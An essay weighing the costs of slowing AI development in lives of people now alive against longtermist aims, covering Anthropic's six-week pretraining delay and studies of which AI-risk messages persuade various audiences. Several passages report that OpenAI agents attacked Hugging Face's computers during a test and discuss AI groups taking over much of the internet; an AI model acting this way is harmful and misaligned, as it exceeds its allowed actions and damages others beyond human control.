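Rapid progress could hurt living people even if AI never tried to kill them. *an ai slowdown is better than a pause*, a post on LessWrong, considers a case in which AI replaces 90% of white-collar jobs within ten years. The post supports the goal of a world in which nobody has to work, but warns that a sudden change could cause riots or even civil war. With more time, people could retrain and governments could introduce an income for those who lost their jobs.

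On the present-lives measure, these harms are a reason to develop AI more slowly, though they are unlikely to outweigh the deaths during a delay if AI would prevent every death. Suppose a year's delay removed a 1% chance of wars that would kill 100 million people. The delay would save one million people in expectation, but up to 68 million people would die whom AI would have saved. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, that number would fall to 6.8 million, and a few benefits as large as avoiding these wars could offset much of the loss.

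Amodei worries more about attacks by AI systems themselves. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This danger is near enough to concern people who don't consider distant generations, and slower development would give companies more time to prevent it.

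### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said the company now required "a higher standard of alignment and security" for its next generation of models. It would use the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model without any safeguards. No safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

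Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's existing models remain available and that more than 100 technical employees are moving from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. He suggested that a law could require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

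Neither measure counts strongly against delays this short. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long the waiting periods would delay superintelligence. The next table applies Barnett's arithmetic to these delays, again assuming that AI would prevent every death.

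| Policy | Estimated delay | Most lives it could cost | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one model's pretraining | 2–3 days | 370,000–560,000 | 0.005–0.007 points |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | 6.9 million | 0.08 points |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | 23 million | 0.3 points |
| Two-year slowdown | 2 years | 136 million | 1.7 points |

Half a million deaths would be a heavy loss if the delay achieved nothing, but only a tiny reduction in risk is needed to justify the delay. Six weeks of work on security could plausibly lower the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point if it stopped a dangerous model from being stolen. Nobody can check this, and a commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the delay was even real, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining some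 models and need its computers for the next stage. Another commenter thought someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause.

Critics mostly complain that Anthropic is doing too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who offers to slow to 85 when only stopping would be safe.

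Amodei's statements support a longer delay than any he has announced. He thinks that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He has also put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. If that meant everyone dying, and a two-year delay halved that chance, the delay would save a billion living people in expectation and lose at most 136 million. Things could go very badly without killing everyone, so this probably overstates the benefit, but the delay would still save more people than it lost if only a seventh as many would have died. Gould and Bostock doubt that his current proposals would delay AI by a year or two.

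How much a year of delay achieves also depends on when it happens. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because AI systems were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. If he is right, pausing in 2023 would have been a poor choice on either measure, since it would have lost time and hardly reduced the risk.

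### Pauses of a decade or more

Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a much longer slowdown, proposed by the AI Futures Project, that would delay superintelligence until 2040. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, the delay is as long as Barnett's ten-year pause. Lifland argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with confidence how to align superintelligence. He would like AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international agreement, above all with China.

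Someone who thinks the delay would cut the risk from 25% to 5% can support it entirely for the sake of people now alive, because it would save an expected 1.6 billion of them and lead to at most 680 million deaths. Someone who shares Barnett's estimate of 4% can't support it on those grounds, unless AI would prevent far fewer deaths than he assumes. A longtermist could support the delay in either case, as long as it lowered the total risk of extinction.

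Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The benefits he describes go largely to people now alive, so they matter less to a longtermist. But the danger of a less careful competitor matters on both measures. A commenter on the six-week delay gave a hypothetical in which AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it and only a 60% chance if a rival does. If a rival would take over, Anthropic would raise the risk by 20 percentage points by stopping alone, which would be much worse for both living people and future generations.

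An international agreement could avoid that problem, but its members would still have to decide when to end the pause. People who count only the living would want to end it once another year of pausing would lower the risk by less than about 0.8 points. Longtermists would want to continue longer, perhaps for decades, but they would also have reason to fear an agreement that nobody could end, since never building superintelligence could prevent nearly as many future lives as extinction would.

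## Which arguments persuade which audiences

A long pause in AI development would need support from voters and politicians, so people who want one have to decide whether to warn that AI might kill everyone now alive or that it might prevent all later generations from existing. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Alexander recommended telling most audiences that AI might kill "you and everyone you know", rather than starting with people in the year 30,000.

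Alexander's reasoning is partly about which objections each warning invites. Someone who hears that AI may soon kill them will probably ask how likely that is, which is the question Alexander wants to discuss. Someone who hears about the year 30,000 may ask whether anyone can predict effects so far away, or why people living then should come before people suffering today. A commenter added that nobody will work on AI safety without accepting the arguments about AI, so starting with longtermism only adds a second thing to persuade them of.

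MacAskill replied that the best argument depends heavily on the listener, and that people who know a subject well are bad at guessing how it sounds to newcomers. Small changes in wording, such as saying "the unborn" instead of "future generations", can matter a lot. He had also noticed that many people hated the idea of AI risk and associated it with tech bros or doomsday cults.

Another commenter, a psychology professor, agreed with Alexander about newcomers but thought that people who are already convinced also need a hopeful picture of the distant future. It reminds them what they are trying to save, while constant talk of extinction can leave them exhausted or fatalistic. The professor suspected that hopeful visions would also attract some newcomers, including religious people, as long as the future looked familiar, but that a galaxy full of machines might repel them. The professor called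 this a hunch, and nobody seems to have tested it.

### No direct test

No published experiment appears to have compared Alexander's two warnings. A direct test would give two similar groups accounts of AI differing only in whether they end with the readers' own deaths or the loss of future generations, then measure what each group believed and did. Researchers have instead compared extinction with other harms, or the word "longtermism" with other terms.

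MacAskill's reply cites early message tests by Rethink Priorities, in which educated members of the public reacted about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. One of the three most successful messages used the Covid-19 pandemic as a reason to prepare for other threats to humanity's long-term future. Another warned that your children or grandchildren could well face a disaster, and the third described a good future for our children's children. None of them mentioned AI, and they don't clearly belong to either side of the debate. Unborn grandchildren don't count if catastrophe is defined by harm to people alive today, but they are much easier to care about than strangers living many thousands of years from now.

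Rethink Priorities addressed the question more directly in three pilot studies in 2024. In one, about 2,100 American adults rated nine ideas after seeing the name, a description or both. They rated longtermism lowest in all three cases. Its description mentioned influencing a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away". "Global catastrophic risk reduction", described as work on threats such as pandemics and nuclear war, was fairly popular. In another pilot, about 1,200 British adults rated AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction highest and longtermism lowest. Rethink Priorities estimates that about 70% of people would choose even the second least popular idea, effective giving, over longtermism.

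These results support Alexander's advice not to start with longtermism. They are weaker evidence for his own pitch, because the studies didn't test a warning that AI might kill the reader. The studies also compared longtermism, a moral view, with alternatives that were mostly practical projects, which people may prefer even if they care about the distant future. Longtermism was somewhat more popular with younger people, though still not very popular.

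The remaining pilot suggests that mentioning the end of humanity doesn't always put people off. About 1,400 Americans rated causes described in either moderate or more controversial terms. They liked pandemic preparedness about equally whether the description mentioned stronger health systems or pandemics that could destroy humanity. People who had just lived through Covid-19 may have needed little persuading that pandemics are dangerous.

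Rethink Priorities set up prediction markets on six of the comparisons before publishing the results. The markets got four wrong; for example, traders expected British people to prefer effective giving over AI safety. This is a reason to be cautious about anyone's intuitions, including Alexander's, about what persuades the public.

### Extinction against jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared warnings about extinction with warnings about other harms from AI to find out which would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each of 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen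 messages.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, which also gave the most consistent results. Existential risk came last and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest participants. People may therefore respond better to a weapon they can picture than to extinction in general, even though AI could cause extinction through such a weapon.

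Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about existential risk did worse than messages about jobs and children. They conclude that existential risk fails because it seems abstract and distant and has no immediate personal stakes. Alexander's pitch is designed to make the stakes personal, but the study doesn't show whether it does better than MacAskill's. The messages within each theme differed in tactics, such as stating a risk or telling a story, so the study wasn't designed to compare appeals to the reader's own death with appeals to the loss of future generations.

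The psychology that Trippenbach and colleagues cite doesn't settle that question either. One theory is that people push away reminders of their own death, which would make "kill you and everyone you know" a poor opening. Another is that people pay more attention to information that concerns them personally, which would make the same opening more persuasive than an appeal to distant generations. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence for these mechanisms in the case of AI.

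Their method also only ranks the messages against each other, so one of the 18 would come last even if all of them would make people act. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, one for the campaign agency Blue State, and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They have a professional interest in finding messages that campaigns can use, but they take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to rank low.

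Extinction also came last in a British trial that used a different method. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal by the research group Social Change Lab, proposed giving people material about different harms, then measuring whether they would sign a petition or join a campaign. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on LessWrong, reports the results for 3,467 British adults in March 2026. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

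The post is a second-hand account. It reports that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while Trippenbach and colleagues describe concern as steady at around 60%. The low score for extinction still fits their results. The two studies disagree more about jobs, which came first in America but did only moderately well in Britain. The American focus groups suggest one explanation. People worried a great deal about their jobs, but they often saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the problem with politics.

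According to a policy advocate who summarised the British trial, reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. If so, the trouble with Alexander's pitch may be that it names the outcome without explaining how it would happen. Someone who understands how AI could help make a weapon has more reason to believe that AI could kill them.

### What warnings about extinction do change

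A message can change what people believe without making them act. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

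Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and job losses, which still worried them much more. This is good evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI is already doing. A campaign can therefore mention both without one warning undermining the other, at least in the short term.

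A longer explanation may change more minds than a headline. In a pilot study described in *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson asked people to read a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These numbers probably overstate the effect, because people who have just read a warning may feel they ought to say it moved them. The pilot also tested only one article, so it can't show whether a different argument would have worked better.

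### Letters from the future

If Alexander is wrong and future generations are the more persuasive subject, vivid stories about them should move people. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tested this with climate change. Their main analysis covers 1,654 American parents who read about two versions of 2050, one after strong climate policies and one after weak ones. Some read a factual report. Others read a letter that an AI wrote as a stranger in 2050 or as the parent's own child, using the child's name, age and location.

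Both letters increased empathy for future generations, but neither increased support for climate policies. Parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a charity that plants trees. The share who did was three or four percentage points higher after the letters than after the report, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The letter from the parent's own child worked no better than the stranger's.

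The letters also seemed to make the good future less believable, which could be a problem for the hopeful visions the psychology professor recommends. But this result was exploratory, and the letters described a bad future as well. The groups may not have been fully comparable, because the analysis left out parents who didn't read both scenarios. It kept 659 people who read the report, but only 515 and 480 in the two letter groups.

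The children in the study were 15 or younger, so even the present-lives measure would count them. People in the year 30,000 are harder to imagine and can't write as the child of anyone alive today, so the experiment gives little reason to expect a letter from them to change policy preferences. But Powdthavee and colleagues also cite a study in 63 countries in which writing a letter *to* future generations was one of the most effective ways to increase support for climate policy. Writers have to find their own reasons to care, which may work better than reading someone else's.

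### Why people reject the 2023 statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement doesn't specify whether extinction matters because of the people who would die or because of those who would never be born, so people who hold either definition of catastrophe can agree with it.

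A Rethink Priorities survey found that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports agreement among 70% of 1,001 American voters in July 2023 and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. This gap doesn't necessarily mean the students were less worried about dying, because the surveys took place a year apart and students at one university differ from voters in many ways besides age.

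Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons given by the 31% of a new sample who disagreed with the statement. One answer could contain several reasons.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems are more important | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will stay in control of AI | 9% |
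| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

The people who gave these reasons doubted that the danger was real, close or as serious as other problems. They didn't say that future generations don't matter, and a calculation with 10^16 future lives doesn't address any of their doubts. Alexander's pitch at least turns the discussion to those doubts, but someone who thinks AI can't kill anyone won't be persuaded just by hearing that they would be among the victims.

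The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war also caused some of the disagreement. Many respondents thought it extreme, though some of them still wanted rules for AI. Others said climate change was more urgent. Among those who disagreed, 43% of younger people said other priorities were more important, compared with 28% of older people. Comparing AI to other dangers shows how serious it might be, but it can also prompt people to argue for the cause they already care about.

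Several objections depended on what AI could do in 2023. One person cited Siri's trouble with dictation as evidence that dangerous AI was far away. Others thought AI could do only what people programmed it to do, or that someone could simply switch it off. Events since then have given campaigners better answers to these objections.

### Conservative and liberal voters

One such event changed the results of a message test while it was under way. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it.

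In the first round, the script said people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like speculation in July now seemed plausible to them.

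The story may not explain the whole result, because the second script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction and argued that AI was dehumanising people instead of making them stupid. Focus groups are also too small to measure national opinion. But the result fits the objections to the 2023 statement, since a real attack counters the complaint that AI isn't a threat yet, while people have to take an executive's warning on trust.

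The most successful script discussed jobs, children and privacy first, then Hugging Face, and then catastrophe. It ended by proposing specific rules, such as government testing and a way to switch off AI systems in a crisis. Conservatives accepted these more readily than "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Liberals liked the rules too, but some doubted that companies would obey them. Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if America held back, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

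Participants in the first round supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for testing may therefore not need to persuade voters that AI could kill everyone, but a campaign for a ten-year pause probably does, because living people would give up much more and present harms alone are unlikely to justify that.

### Politicians and officials

Warnings about extinction seem to have worked better with politicians than with the public. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used such warnings to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. The post argues against using extinction to mobilise the public, so exaggerating this success would not help its case.

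The campaign had no comparison group, so other arguments might have persuaded just as many politicians. Speaking to a politician directly gives a campaigner time to explain how a catastrophe could happen and to answer objections, which an 18-message survey doesn't. A politician who signs a statement also hasn't yet voted for anything that requires a sacrifice.

Officials who have to justify spending may prefer a cost-benefit argument. Ord thinks this argument can influence civil servants who must apply cost-benefit tests, but bores or even repels many voters and politicians. He believes concern for future generations can be popular with both groups. Shulman and Thornley accept that advocates can use longtermist arguments to win support for measures that pass their cost-benefit test. These are judgements by people who have thought about policy, and no experiment has compared how the arguments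 affect officials.

### Donors and committed supporters

There is even less evidence about donors. The climate letters tested only whether parents would give away 50 cents, which is weak evidence of how someone would decide where to give $1 million. Longtermism may be less popular among likely donors than its prominence suggests. A survey in the effective altruism community found less support for longtermism than the organisers and hundreds of participants had predicted.

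MacAskill worries mainly about what supporters do after an argument persuades them. Suppose a donor funds AI safety only because AI might kill her family. If progress slows and the danger recedes, she may stop giving, whereas a longtermist would look for the next best way to protect the future. The donor may also see little point in preventing a regime that leaves everyone alive but locks in bad values for a million years. MacAskill compares this to telling people to eat less meat for their health. They may eat less beef and more chicken, which doesn't help if the real aim of the advice was to help animals.

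Longtermist appeals have the same problem. A donor who cares about the distant future might move her money from AI safety to refuges, which would do almost nothing for people now alive. Anyone who wants lasting support for a particular project needs an argument that still justifies it when circumstances change.

### AI researchers

AI researchers know more about the technology than voters do, but they don't always know more about the arguments that it is dangerous. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of AI experts in which those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. This suggests that explaining the technical arguments could persuade some sceptics. But people who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to read about AI safety, so the survey can't show that reading about it made them afraid.

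Alexander's pitch could also backfire with this audience. MacAskill worries that people who think about what AI means for their own generation will notice how much they could gain if it goes well. If they think the risk is small, they may favor building it faster, a view he considers common in Silicon Valley. Bostrom's timing model shows that this view can be reasonable for someone who counts only living people and expects AI to give them much longer lives.

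Ordinary voters seem less likely to react this way. Engagious also tested an optimistic script about AI's benefits, and participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, longevity and the economy. Someone who doesn't expect AI to cure ageing has little reason to accept a risk of death for the chance of a cure. The danger MacAskill describes is therefore probably greatest among researchers and investors, who are more likely to believe in the benefits and can do more to speed up the technology.

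### Campaigning on a different harm

Choosing arguments by how well they test with the public may be dishonest. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction but criticises groups that survey the public to find messages that will turn people against AI. The criticism applies most clearly to a group that fears extinction but talks about jobs only because that wins more support. MacAskill is similarly uneasy about any plan that doesn't promote what its supporters fundamentally care about.

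Trippenbach and colleagues propose starting with everyday harms and openly connecting them to rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. For example, a chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. A campaigner can sincerely want those rules for both reasons. But Trippenbach and colleagues admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing to prevent an AI from killing everyone.
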